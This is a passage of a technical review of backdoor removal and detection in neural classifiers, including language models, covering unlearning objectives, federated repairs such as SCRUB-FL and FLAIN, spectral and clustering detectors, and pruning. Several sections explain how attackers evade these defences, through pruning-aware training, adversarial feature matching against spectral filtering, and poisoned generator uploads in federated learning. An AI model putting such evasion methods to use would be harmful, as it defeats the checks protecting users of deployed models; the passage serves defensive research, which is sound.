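In the same experiment, a model retrained without the forgotten tenth still classified 94.3% of it correctly, because those images resemble the rest. Retraining without the data therefore does not produce uniform outputs on it. Likewise, a clean model would usually classify a triggered stop sign as a stop sign. A uniform output is correct for an outlier, which has no right class, but the triggered stop sign still has a true label. Training the model to give uniform outputs on triggered images lowers ASR without teaching it to restore that label.

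The uniform loss may not change the predicted class. The version of Khosrowshahli and colleagues' method with a uniform target and combined gradients misclassified only 1.4% of the forgotten images, which suggests that training flattened the probabilities but usually left the same class with the highest one. In backdoor repair, this would be a failure. If a triggered image gets 0.12 for the target class and about 0.098 for each of the other nine, the uniform loss is within 0.002 of its minimum, but the model still predicts the target class and the image counts towards ASR. The uniform loss does not rule this out, though the preservation loss makes it less likely in the backdoor case because it does not reward predicting the target class on images of other classes. Wehbi and colleagues' best result, an ASR of 3.88%, shows that the uniform loss can change the predicted class in practice.

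A model under repair could also learn to recognise the generator's artefacts in synthetic samples and give uniform outputs only for those, while the real trigger keeps working. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem when they used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. Samples from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to imitate real images, hardly helped either. False alarms on CIFAR-10 were 32.3% without the GAN samples, 37.3% with them and 11.8% after further training with real images. The problem is less likely when the sample is an ordinary photograph with a patch added, because only the patch distinguishes it from a clean image.

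### The same output with and without the trigger

A fourth objective compares each input with its triggered copy. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train text classifiers so that inserting the trigger changes nothing. For a clean text $x$ and its triggered copy $x'$, their method (TICU) minimises

$$\ell\bigl(y,f(x)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x)\Vert f(x')\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x')\Vert f(x)\bigr) + 0.1\,\bigl[1-\cos(h(x),h(x'))\bigr] + 0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_b\rVert^2.$$

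The first term is the preservation loss. The two divergences make the outputs more similar, the cosine term does the same for the internal representations $h$, and the last term keeps the parameters near those of the backdoored model, $\theta_b$.

If the output on the clean text stays fixed, the first divergence has the gradient $f_k(x') - f_k(x)$ on the scores of the triggered copy, so minimising it amounts to relabelling the copy with the model's output on the clean text. When the model gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on a triggered text, this gradient is about as large as it would be with the true label. The divergence also covers texts that belong to the target class, so it penalises trigger shifting directly. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most $\epsilon$ means that the trigger changes no class's probability by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which is ten percentage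 points for $\epsilon = 0.02$. As Chapagain and colleagues note, this bound does not cover triggers missing from the training samples.

The TICU experiments covered five language models, from BERT to Mistral 7B, on film reviews, hate speech and news topics. The three triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure (HiddenKiller). The main measure was triggered accuracy, which is restored accuracy with the trigger inserted into texts of every class. On this measure, TICU came closer than the strongest competing method to a model retrained on clean data in 30 of 45 settings. It did worse on attack success rate (ASR), where lower is better, and had a lower rate than that competitor in only 17 of the 45.

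The results for LLaMA-2 on film reviews with HiddenKiller show why the two measures disagree. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a competing method that treats triggered outputs as bad answers to avoid, had an ASR of 6.0%, compared with 20.0% for TICU. But its triggered accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 79.4% for TICU and 79.0% for the retrained model. The test set has about as many positive as negative reviews, so the NPO model must have misclassified roughly 60% of the triggered reviews whose true label was the target class. This is trigger shifting, although the result varied widely over three runs.

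TICU can fail too. For Mistral on news topics with HiddenKiller, ASR was 69% and triggered accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining. In the ablation, removing the last term, which holds the parameters near the backdoored ones, did the most damage; in one setting ASR rose from 9.3% to 40.9%. This is puzzling because one would expect that term to protect the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues say that it stabilises training and prevents trigger shifting, but shifting cannot explain the rise because ASR measures only flips to the original target class.

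TICU samples triggers from a distribution that it estimates from poisoned training texts. A separate tool, CUBE, finds these texts by looking for small, compact clusters in the model's representations, and TICU then extracts overrepresented words or phrases, or the sentence template, from them. Chapagain and colleagues don't report how accurately CUBE finds the poisoned texts, and they did not test TICU with the true trigger, so it is unclear how many of the failures come from detection and how many from the objective. A defender without the poisoned data would need trigger inversion instead, and it would have to produce a trigger that can be inserted into a clean input, because a sample generated from noise has no clean copy to compare it with.

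## A federated server that learns trigger-like samples from its clients

A federated server has no triggered images, but malicious clients train on them. In Wehbi and colleagues' method, SCRUB-FL, every client picks out suspicious images from its own training data and fits a small generator to them. Each client sends its generator to the server but keeps the images. The server uses the generators to make the trigger-like samples for the uniform-prediction objective. This gives the server a source of information about the trigger besides the finished model. The generators help only if the clients pick out the right images and train the generators honestly.

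### Other repairs and what they require

A server that knows which client attacked can subtract that client's updates from the final model. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, compute

$$W' = W^T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_i^t,$$

where $W^T$ is the model after the last round, $N$ the number of clients and $\Delta_i^t$ the update that attacker $i$ sent in round $t$. The server only has to store a running sum of each client's updates. The subtraction damages the model badly, because the honest clients computed their later updates on top of the attacker's. To restore it, the server uses knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The damaged model learns from the original, backdoored one on unlabelled clean images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the outputs to imitate are those of a normal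 classifier.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network started with 84.1% clean accuracy and 96.2% ASR. Subtraction reduced these to 32.9% and 0%, and distillation then brought them to 84.8% and 2.2%, about the same as retraining without the attacker (84.3% and 3.8%). The 0% ASR after subtraction means little by itself, since that model misclassified two thirds of clean images. The experiments also confirmed that honest training does not remove a backdoor, since ASR stayed between 76% and 100% in all eight combinations of dataset and network when the honest clients continued training the backdoored model.

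Finding the attacker is the difficult part, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues leave it to other methods. The backdoor can survive if the server misses any attackers. In a distributed attack on handwritten digits, four clients each trained on one fragment of a trigger. Subtracting one attacker's updates disabled that attacker's fragment, but the complete trigger still worked until the server had subtracted the updates of at least two of the four. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) lists the same two requirements for this kind of repair, a record of past updates and an identified client.

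The server can also train a generator itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ADFL*, appear to do this. As Wehbi and colleagues describe the method, the server trains a GAN to produce samples that reflect the backdoor in the global model, relabels them with a clean reference model and removes the backdoor by distillation. The server needs labelled clean data, and the repair fails if the GAN does not learn the backdoor pattern. (The citation number beside this description leads to a different paper, but the description fits ADFL, whose subtitle mentions adversarial distillation.)

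In *FLIP*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues rely on the honest clients instead. In each round, an honest client runs trigger inversion on the global model, stamps the recovered triggers on its own images, keeps the true labels, and trains on these images along with clean data. Averaging then passes this hardening on to the global model. At test time, the system also rejects inputs on which the model has low confidence. When attackers took part in every round, FLIP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 84.7% to 22.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 71.3%. Seven of the eight aggregation rules they compared left ASR above 60%, and the eighth reduced accuracy to 40%. But when each attacker took part in only one round, several simple rules achieved lower ASR and higher accuracy than FLIP.

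Zhang, Tao and colleagues call FLIP a provable defence. Their theorem covers logistic regression with one honest and one malicious client. It guarantees that hardening does not reduce the model's loss on triggered inputs if the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one. A client that does not know the real trigger cannot check that condition. The experiments covered only patch triggers.

Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, need no help from the clients. After training, the server passes a few clean images through the model and finds the inputs to a fully connected layer that are almost inactive. Backdoors often use such inputs. FLAIN reverses the change that training made to their weights, so a weight that started at $w_0$ and ended at $w$ becomes

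$$w^* = w_0 - (w - w_0).$$

Suppose a weight into the target class grew from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, and the trigger raises the corresponding input to 5. Before the repair, the weight contributes 4.5 to the target score. Setting it to zero would remove that contribution. FLAIN instead reverses the increase, subtracting 0.8 from the original 0.1 to give a weight of −0.7 and a contribution of −3.5. Either change has little effect on a clean image, where the input is perhaps 0.01. FLAIN extends the reversal to more inputs until accuracy on the clean images falls by a set tolerance, at most 3.5 points.

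With ten clients, four of them malicious, and unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, FLAIN reduced the average ASR across three attacks from 94.5% to 1.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.0%. The server needed 60 clean images per class and the layer's initial weights, which it had chosen itself.

| Method | When it acts | Clean data at the server | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction and distillation | After training | Unlabelled images | The attacker's identity and the sum of its updates |
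| ADFL | After training | Labelled images | A GAN that captures the backdoor |
| FLIP | During training | None | Honest clients invert triggers and train on them |
| FLAIN | After training | 20 to 60 labelled images per class | The initial weights of one layer |
| SCRUB-FL | During and after training | 500 labelled images | Every client flags images and trains a generator |

Two related methods exclude malicious clients during training, before a backdoor gets into the global model. In *FilterFL* (2023), the server generates one sample per class that reflects backdoor knowledge, and leaves out any client model that confidently assigns the sample to its target class. This requires no clean data. In SURA, from *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server applies unlearning to each client's model with a few clean images and looks for clients whose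 loss responds differently. With ten clean images, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was 0.53%.

### Flagging suspicious images

SCRUB-FL uses two existing methods for finding poisoned images in a training set. Both analyse the network's internal features one class label at a time. Images with the target label include ordinary members of the class and triggered images of other things, and the network should represent the two groups differently.

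Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the features vary most. Let $h_j$ be the feature vector of image $j$, $\bar h$ the average over all images with the same label, and $v$ the top singular vector of the centred features, which gives that direction. The outlier score is

$$\tau_j = \bigl((h_j-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

If the triggered images form a group well away from the clean ones, most of the variation lies along the line between the two groups, and the smaller group gets the higher scores. The defender assumes a maximum number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many, taking those with the highest scores, and retrains.

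Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the groups are far enough apart. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images, less than half, is poisoned, and each group has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A squared distance of at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ between the group averages is then enough. The required distance grows as the poisoned fraction shrinks, from about 4.5 standard deviations at 30% poisoning to about 11 at 5%.

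On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 made a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. Removing the outliers and retraining brought the misclassification rate to within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. When Tran and colleagues added aeroplanes with one altered pixel to the bird class, the largest singular value in the feature statistics rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

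Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce their dimension and split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres. In their tests, more than 99% of poisoned images ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

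However, k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore add a test before treating either cluster as poisoned. They can compare the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half and poisoned ones did not. They can also use the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, or train a new model without the suspect cluster and check whether it gives those images their current label.

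SCRUB-FL simplifies both methods. After each round of local training, a client computes a spectral score without the square,

$$s_j = (h_j-\bar h)\cdot v,$$

and flags images whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. It also splits every class in two and flags the smaller cluster, without any further test. The suspicious set is the union of everything that either method flags. Wehbi and colleagues combine the two so that one can catch what the other misses. That is a reasonable aim, because the methods have different weaknesses. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, do not separate well in feature space, yet the spectral score often found such triggers in the tests of Tran and colleagues.

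### From flagged images to unlearning

Each client then trains a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) on its suspicious set. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into images. A second network, the critic $D$, gives each image a score and tries to score the flagged images higher than the generated ones. The standard objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\bigl[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\bigr],$$

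where $x$ is a flagged image and $\hat x$ a random mixture of a flagged and a generated image. The first two terms measure how far apart the scores are. The third, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope of the critic close to 1, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap without limit just by multiplying its scores.

With the slope limited to 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to match the flagged ones. Suppose each image is a single brightness value, 5 for all flagged images and 3 for all generated ones. A critic with slope 1 gives a gap of 2, the true distance. A critic with slope 10 gives a gap of 20 but incurs a penalty of $81\lambda_{gp}$. The generator reduces the distance by moving its images towards 5. Wehbi and colleagues chose this type of GAN because it trains more stably on small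 datasets. Their printed formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward the steep critic. This is presumably a misprint, since a GAN trained that way would be unlikely to work.

A client trains its GAN for 20 epochs, discards the critic and sends the generator's parameters $\phi_i$ to the server with its classifier update. The server averages the generators from the round, giving each client equal weight whatever the size of its suspicious set. It sends the average back to the clients at the start of the next round but does not use it to judge their updates.

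After the last round, the server draws 1,000 samples from the averaged generator. It then trains the classifier without the clients for ten epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. The objective is three times the uniform loss on the generated samples plus cross-entropy on 500 labelled clean images.

### The reported results

The experiments simulate 100 clients, 20 of which take part in each round, for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on GTSRB. The data are split unevenly, so some clients have many images of one class and few of another. Between 20% and 40% of the clients are malicious, and each poisons 30% of its data with patch triggers. In a one-to-one attack, one trigger leads to one target class. A one-to-N attack uses several triggers, each with its own target. An N-to-one attack works only when several triggers appear together.

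The table shows averages over the three attacks and three proportions of malicious clients, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.67 | 96.18 | 98.39 | 99.08 |
| FLAME | 56.96 | 65.21 | 67.94 | 47.22 |
| FLTrust | 65.16 | 70.87 | 68.43 | 54.78 |
| Fine-pruning | 72.65 | 42.43 | 8.67 | 9.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | 66.98 | 37.26 | 12.70 | 8.62 |
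| SCRUB-FL | 77.88 | 91.23 | 4.04 | 3.88 |

SCRUB-FL has the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy of the five defences on both datasets. Compared with no defence, it loses 3.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, its ASR stays between 3.4% and 5.1% in all nine conditions, whereas the ASR for Neural Cleanse exceeds 36% in one of them.

A clean model with the same accuracy, and with its errors spread evenly across classes, would have an ASR of about 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on GTSRB, which has more classes. The 4.04% on CIFAR-10 is not far above this baseline, but the 3.88% on GTSRB is almost twenty times as high as its baseline, which suggests that some of the backdoor remains there.

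The comparison with the other repairs is less convincing. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, Neural Cleanse left a GTSRB model with 92.9% accuracy and an ASR of 0.1%. In the federated experiments, the same method leaves 37.26% accuracy. The attacks in these experiments are more severe, and 500 reference images would give only about 12 per traffic sign, but Wehbi and colleagues don't report how much clean data they gave the competing repairs or how they tuned them. The 59-point loss in accuracy may therefore be due to the settings as much as to the method.

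They also did not compare SCRUB-FL with FLAIN, the most relevant competitor. When Ding and colleagues tested FLAIN on uneven CIFAR-10 data, with 40% malicious clients and 30% poisoned data, it lost 3.0 points of accuracy and left an ASR of 1.8%. Those tests used different networks, triggers and numbers of clients, and the attacks targeted images of a single class, so the results don't show that FLAIN is better. But FLAIN achieved similar figures with 600 clean images and no work by the clients, and a direct comparison would show whether the generators are worth training.

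### Which images the clients actually flag

The suspicious sets must contain many more ordinary images than triggered ones. Honest clients have no triggered images, but their k-means step still flags the smaller cluster of every class. If clean classes split into roughly equal halves, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found, the flagged images make up nearly half of an honest client's data.

By a rough calculation, the generator learns mostly from ordinary images, even if every triggered image is flagged. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 500 per client. If each clean class splits 60 to 40, an honest client flags 200 ordinary images. If all 150 of an attacker's triggered images are flagged, along with 40% of its clean images from other classes (about 126), triggered images make up 14% of everything flagged when 20% of clients are malicious, and 26% when 40% are.

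Adding one of the omitted cluster tests would help, though probably not completely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried the silhouette score and found that many clean sets scored higher than sets mixed with backdoor samples. Those models had natural weaknesses instead of planted backdoors, so the triggered images may have been harder to separate than usual.

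Detection is also unlikely to be perfect on malicious clients, because they poison so much of their data. In a one-to-one attack, an average malicious client has 150 triggered images with the target label and at most 50 clean ones. If k-means separates the two groups correctly, the smaller cluster contains the clean images, and SCRUB-FL flags those. Tran and colleagues and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues both assume that less than half of a class is poisoned, which is not true for this client.

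The spectral score has the same problem. Suppose a share $p$ of the images with the target label is triggered, and ignore the variation within each group. Along $v$, the triggered images then lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the class average. This exceeds the threshold of 1.5 only if $p$ is below about 31%. At $p = 75\%$, the triggered images are 0.58 standard deviations from the average and the clean ones 1.73, on the other side. The method then flags either the clean images or nothing, depending on the sign of $v$, which is arbitrary. Tran and colleagues avoid the sign problem by squaring the score.

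Real features are noisier than this, so some triggered images will cross the threshold. Attackers with unusually many clean images of the target class will also flag more of the triggered ones, and a one-to-N attack spreads the triggered images over several labels. On GTSRB, though, the average attacker's imbalance is greater, because each of the 43 classes has fewer clean images.

SCRUB-FL may reduce ASR so much because the generator picks up enough of the trigger from the images that do get through. Alternatively, the generator may produce images resembling the target class, and training towards uniform outputs on these would make the model less likely to predict that class with or without a trigger. This would lower accuracy on clean images of the target class, but Wehbi and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

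To help decide between these explanations, the server could pass the 1,000 generated samples through the backdoored model and count how many it assigns to the target class. On CIFAR-10, about 10% of ordinary-looking samples would fall in the target class, while samples that activated the backdoor would concentrate there. The same count on a model without the backdoor would be needed to rule out samples that simply look like the target class. Wehbi and colleagues do not report this rate or show any generated images. They call the samples trigger-approximating but have not tested whether the samples meet the definition of a trigger-like sample.

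### The ablation and the missing controls

The ablation tests the two detection methods separately on CIFAR-10. These are averages over its nine conditions:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | 70.7 | 5.8 |
| Spectral score only | 77.0 | 5.3 |
| Both | 77.9 | 4.0 |

ASR stays low in all three versions, so the detection method matters little for removing the backdoor. Clean accuracy varies more. Wehbi and colleagues say that clustering alone gives a less precise suspicious set, which makes the generator noisier. But the combined set contains every image that clustering flags, plus some added by the spectral score. It can be more precise only if the added images are mostly triggered ones, and even then most of the ordinary images stay in.

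Random variation may explain part of the difference. With clustering only, accuracy in one-to-N attacks is 63.0%, 65.5% and 78.1% as the share of malicious clients rises from 20% to 40%, although a stronger attack should make the repair harder. The ablation table gives a single number for each condition and no measure of variation between runs.

The text of the ablation also disagrees with its table. For one-to-one attacks with 40% malicious clients, the text gives 38.08% accuracy without the spectral score and 68.96% for the full method, while the table gives 69.08% and 76.96%. Removing the spectral score therefore lowers accuracy by 31 points according to the text, but by only 8 according to the table. The table is more likely to be right, since its entries for the full method average to exactly the published 77.88%. According to the text, the full method has the lowest ASR in six of the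 nine conditions, but in the table it has the lowest in seven.

The ablation leaves out the most important comparison, training on the 500 reference images alone, so we can't tell how much of the repair comes from the generated samples. Clean training alone probably would not remove these backdoors. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that it left an ASR of 88% for patch triggers, and honest clients also had little effect in the experiments of Wu, Zhu and colleagues. However, both results come from other models and training settings.

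Showing that the trigger matters would require a further comparison, in which the clients train their generators on randomly chosen images instead of flagged ones. If ASR still fell to around 4%, the uniform loss would be lowering it without any information about the trigger, and the detection step would be unnecessary.

### The reference images

The 500 reference images come from the test set, and Wehbi and colleagues do not say whether they excluded them when measuring accuracy. The images make up 5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so even if the repaired model had memorised all of them, including them would overstate accuracy by little more than one point. On GTSRB the error would be less than half a point.

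In practice, a server may not have such images. Wehbi and colleagues criticise ADFL for needing labelled clean data, which they consider contrary to the privacy principles of federated learning, and aim to build a defence that needs none at the server. SCRUB-FL still needs such images, though fewer than many repairs do, and Wehbi and colleagues list reducing this dependence as future work. Images from the test set also match the test distribution exactly, while a server that collects its own may get a poorer match and lose more accuracy.

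### Attackers who do not follow the protocol

SCRUB-FL assumes that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise run the prescribed software. They train and upload their generators as honest clients do, and cannot see which images the software flags. Wehbi and colleagues argue that an attacker would comply to avoid being excluded. Zhang, Tao and colleagues assume less for FLIP, where malicious clients may also rescale their weights or replace the model. An attacker who controls a device can usually change its software, and the model-replacement attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* requires this.

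Such an attacker can easily evade SCRUB-FL by training the generator on clean images only. The upload would look normal, because honest clients' generators also learn from ordinary images. If all the attackers did this, the averaged generator would contain no information about the trigger.

They could also do active harm. The server averages generators without checking them, so the scaling trick used to replace a classifier should also work on the generator. The repair depends only on the last round's generator, so one successful upload in that round could be enough. If the attacker's generator produced convincing stop signs, the server would train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on stop signs, with only the 500 reference images to counteract this.

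## Neuron entanglement and the cost of pruning

Most of the repairs described so far lower clean accuracy. One possible reason is neuron entanglement, where the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons. Pruning, which deletes neurons from the trained network, is the most direct way to look for it. Deleting the neurons that the backdoor uses lowers clean accuracy very little unless the ordinary task also uses them.

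### What deleting a shared neuron does

In an invented example, a classifier gives a clean photograph of a cat 6 points for "cat", 4.5 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", so the right answer leads by 1.5. One neuron supplies 2 of the 6 points for "cat". When the photograph contains the trigger, the same neuron also adds 8 points to "truck", the target class.

| Image | Neuron | Cat | Dog | Truck | Prediction |
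|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Intact | 6 | 4.5 | 1 | Cat |
| Triggered | Intact | 6 | 4.5 | 9 | Truck |
| Clean | Deleted | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | Dog |
| Triggered | Deleted | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | Dog |
| Clean | At 40% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1 | Cat |
| Triggered | At 40% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | Cat |

Deleting the neuron removes the backdoor but also takes 2 points from "cat". That is more than its lead, so the model now classifies the clean photograph as a dog. The same happens to every clean image whose correct class gets 2 points from this neuron and leads by less than 2. The model also classifies the triggered copy as a dog, so ASR falls but restored accuracy doesn't rise.

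Reducing the neuron's output to between 25% and 50% of its original value, such as 40%, gives the right answer for both versions. Deleting an entangled neuron loses a lot of accuracy, but a method that adjusts weights may lose less.

### How to measure it

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, delete one filter at a time and record what happens to each task. (A filter produces one feature map in a convolutional network, and papers on pruning often call it a neuron.) If $\theta$ is the full network and $\theta_{-j}$ the network without filter $j$, they compute

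$$\text{CLC}_j = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{-j}) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta), \qquad \text{BLC}_j = L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_{-j}) - L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta).$$

The clean loss is measured on clean images with their true labels, and the backdoor loss on triggered images with the target label. Entanglement here means that some filters are hybrid, so deleting one raises both losses. Plots for six attacks on ResNet-18 show hybrid filters, though Li, Jiang and Yi do not count them. They also suggest that each weight inside a hybrid filter may serve only one task, in which case the tasks would be entangled at the level of filters but not of weights. Deleting filters one at a time can also make important filters look redundant, because when two filters do the same job, removing either one has little effect.

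A related measure is the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average change in a neuron's output when an image gains the trigger. TAC shows how strongly the trigger affects a neuron but not whether clean predictions need that neuron. Like the backdoor loss, it requires the real trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it without one in the last hidden layer. They look for the smallest shift $s$ that moves the features $h(x_i)$ of every clean image into class $k$:

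$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\bigl(h(x_i)+s\bigr) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k,$$

where $w_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the shift for the target class correlated strongly with the true TAC.

Feature overlap, unlike neuron entanglement, is measured on whole feature vectors, for example by the cosine similarity between triggered images from other classes and clean images of the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that this similarity is lower than the similarity among clean images of the target class, and that for most attacks it decreases in the deeper layers. But two groups of images can have different features and still activate the same neurons. If two neurons output (3, 1) for clean images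 and (1, 3) for triggered ones, the cosine similarity is only 0.6, but both neurons are active for both groups.

Two tasks that use separate parameters have orthogonal training gradients, but tasks that share parameters can have them too. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal although both tasks use both parameters. Zhu and colleagues' condition for unlearning, that its update be orthogonal to the clean task, therefore does not require separate neurons.

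*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses "entanglement" in another sense, to mean that a model uses the pictured object as well as the trigger when it classifies a triggered image. This makes attacks less effective when the attacker can poison images of only a few classes.

### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on the BadNets observation that triggers activate neurons which are otherwise dormant. The defender passes clean images through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons in increasing order of activity.

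Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) stay the same. The next respond only to the trigger, so ASR falls while accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons needed to classify clean images, and accuracy falls. The defender cannot measure ASR without the trigger, so they use accuracy to decide when to stop. In the experiments, pruning stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

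The tests covered a face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky note. ASR dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When pruning stopped, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

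The full method then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean images to recover accuracy. Fine-tuning alone often leaves the backdoor in place because neurons that are dormant on clean images receive no gradient from them.

### Attacks that create overlap

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also designed an attack against their own pruning step. The attacker, who controls training, proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on clean data.
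2. Delete the neurons that are dormant on clean images.
3. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data, restoring neurons if it cannot learn both tasks.
4. Put the remaining deleted neurons back, with lower biases so that they stay dormant.

The defender's ranking now selects the restored neurons first, which play no part in the backdoor. The remaining neurons handle both the clean task and the backdoor, and made up about 3% of the layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. In the face model, pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech model, reducing ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

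The next table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent. For traffic signs, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

| Model | Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
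| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg argue that sharing neurons has a drawback for the attacker, because clean images activate the backdoor's neurons and fine-tuning then changes them. The traffic-sign results fit this, since fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 42% after the pruning-aware attack and 92% after the ordinary one. The speech results show the opposite, with an ASR of 52% after the pruning-aware attack and 43.5% after the ordinary one. Sharing neurons therefore does not reliably make a backdoor easier to weaken by fine-tuning on clean data.

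In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), Tan and Shokri attacked a different pruning rule, the one used in Neural Cleanse. It ranks neurons by how much their average output changes when the image carries the trigger, and deletes those that change most. They gave the defender the exact trigger. Their simpler attack finds the neurons that this rule would delete and retrains the network so that their signal is a tiny fraction of its former strength. The rule then deletes clean neurons first. In their test, accuracy collapsed while ASR rose, because the backdoor's signal became stronger relative to the rest. This attack lowers the backdoor neurons in the ranking without necessarily giving them a second function.

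Their other attack does aim at overlap. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell from the last hidden layer's features $h(x)$ whether an image carries the trigger. The classifier is trained against it:

$$\min_f\ \ell\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr) - \lambda\,\ell_D\bigl(D(h(x)),\, b(x)\bigr),$$

where $b(x)$ is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and $y$ is the target class for triggered images. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, pruning then removed the backdoor completely only when accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing gives 10%. The attack also works against the spectral score that SCRUB-FL adapts. Filtering by that score left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the training set for ordinary backdoors, but 47 to 69% after this attack.

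Tan and Shokri pruned only the layer whose features they had matched, so the backdoor may still have had separate neurons earlier in the network. More surprisingly, pruning failed on their unmodified models in two of the four combinations of network and dataset, even though the trigger was a plain white square. In one of them, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared. The defender had the real trigger, so a poor reconstruction cannot be the reason. Apparently a simple patch can share neurons with the ordinary task even if the attacker doesn't try to make it do so.

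Model owners sometimes want overlap too. An entangled watermark is a backdoor that owners plant in their own model so they can later recognise a copy. They train it to share features with the ordinary task, so that removing it should make a stolen copy less accurate.

### Backdoors that pruning can isolate

The best evidence that the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate neurons comes from *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023). The method, RNP, needs about 500 clean images and no trigger. It first runs gradient ascent on these images until the network does no better than guessing, which mostly damages the neurons used for the ordinary task. It then freezes the damaged weights and, to restore as much clean accuracy as possible, learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each filter. The multipliers tend to fall for filters that serve the backdoor,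 and RNP deletes those filters from the original network.

A ResNet-18 network has 4,800 filters. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, deleting more of them had this effect:

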